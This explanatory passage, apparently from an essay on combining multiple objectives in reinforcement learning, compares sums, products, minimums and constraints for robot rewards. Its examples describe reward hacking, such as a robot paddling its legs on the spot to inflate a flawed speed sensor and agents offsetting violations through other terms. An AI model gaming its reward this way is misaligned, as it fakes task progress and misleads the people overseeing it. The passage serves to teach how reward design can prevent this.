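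The product protects only the objectives the designer included. A missing objective effectively has an exponent of 0, so if the reward has no term for breaking vases, a robot can break them without lowering its reward.

A product can also reward an agent for inflating a flawed term. Suppose the robot's speed sensor counts leg movements, and a robot at (0.5, 0.5) starts paddling its legs on the spot. Its speed score rises to 1.0 and its energy score falls to 0.3. The geometric mean rises from 0.50 to 0.55, although the robot is no longer moving forward. A sum with equal weights of 0.5 would rise more, from 0.50 to 0.65, while the minimum would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 on speed would also remove the incentive, because the robot had already passed it.

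The agent has a stronger incentive to cheat on a flawed term when that term is the lowest. If speed scores 0.2 and the other term scores 0.8, a small increase in the speed score raises the geometric mean twice as much as the equally weighted sum. Under the minimum, only a higher speed score raises the reward. Rules that favour balance push the agent to work on the term it finds hardest to improve honestly, which may be where cheating is most tempting.

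An agent can compensate for a violation by raising other terms, unless the violation makes its own term exactly zero. Floors, offsets and exponential scores all allow this, as CARLA's penalty factors did.

A commenter on the essay asked whether combining several objectives is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated single objective. For a product it is, and the agent can exploit flaws in the combined score as it can in any other target. The commenter saw other advantages in keeping the objectives separate, since people can then inspect the individual values and change how the agent combines them while it is running.

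Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) point out in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that strict rules also usually favour doing nothing when there are dozens of objectives, because almost any action harms at least one. If an action has an independent 10% chance of harming each of 20 objectives, it harms none of them only 12% of the time. Smith et al. suggest that such a deadlock may be a good time to ask a person for guidance.

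### Limits, balances and totals

These rules express different requirements, so a designer can start by asking the robot's owner what they actually want:

| What the owner wants | Example | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The largest total | Earnings minus electricity costs, in euros | Weighted sum |
| A balance in which proportional gains and losses cancel | Halving energy saved is acceptable if speed doubles | Product |
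| A balance in which only the worst result counts | The worst-served neighbourhood should do as well as possible | Minimum |
| A limit on an average | No more than one fall per 100 crossings | Constraint with a learned multiplier |
| A limit in every episode | The robot always gets home with charge left | Pass-fail test |
| Several limits that may be impossible to meet together | First avoid people, then arrive within 30 minutes, then save energy | Thresholds in order of importance |

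One task can need more than one of these methods. A delivery robot could maximise the product of its service levels in two neighbourhoods, subject to a limit on its average number of falls. If falls were instead a third term in the product, better service could compensate for more falls.
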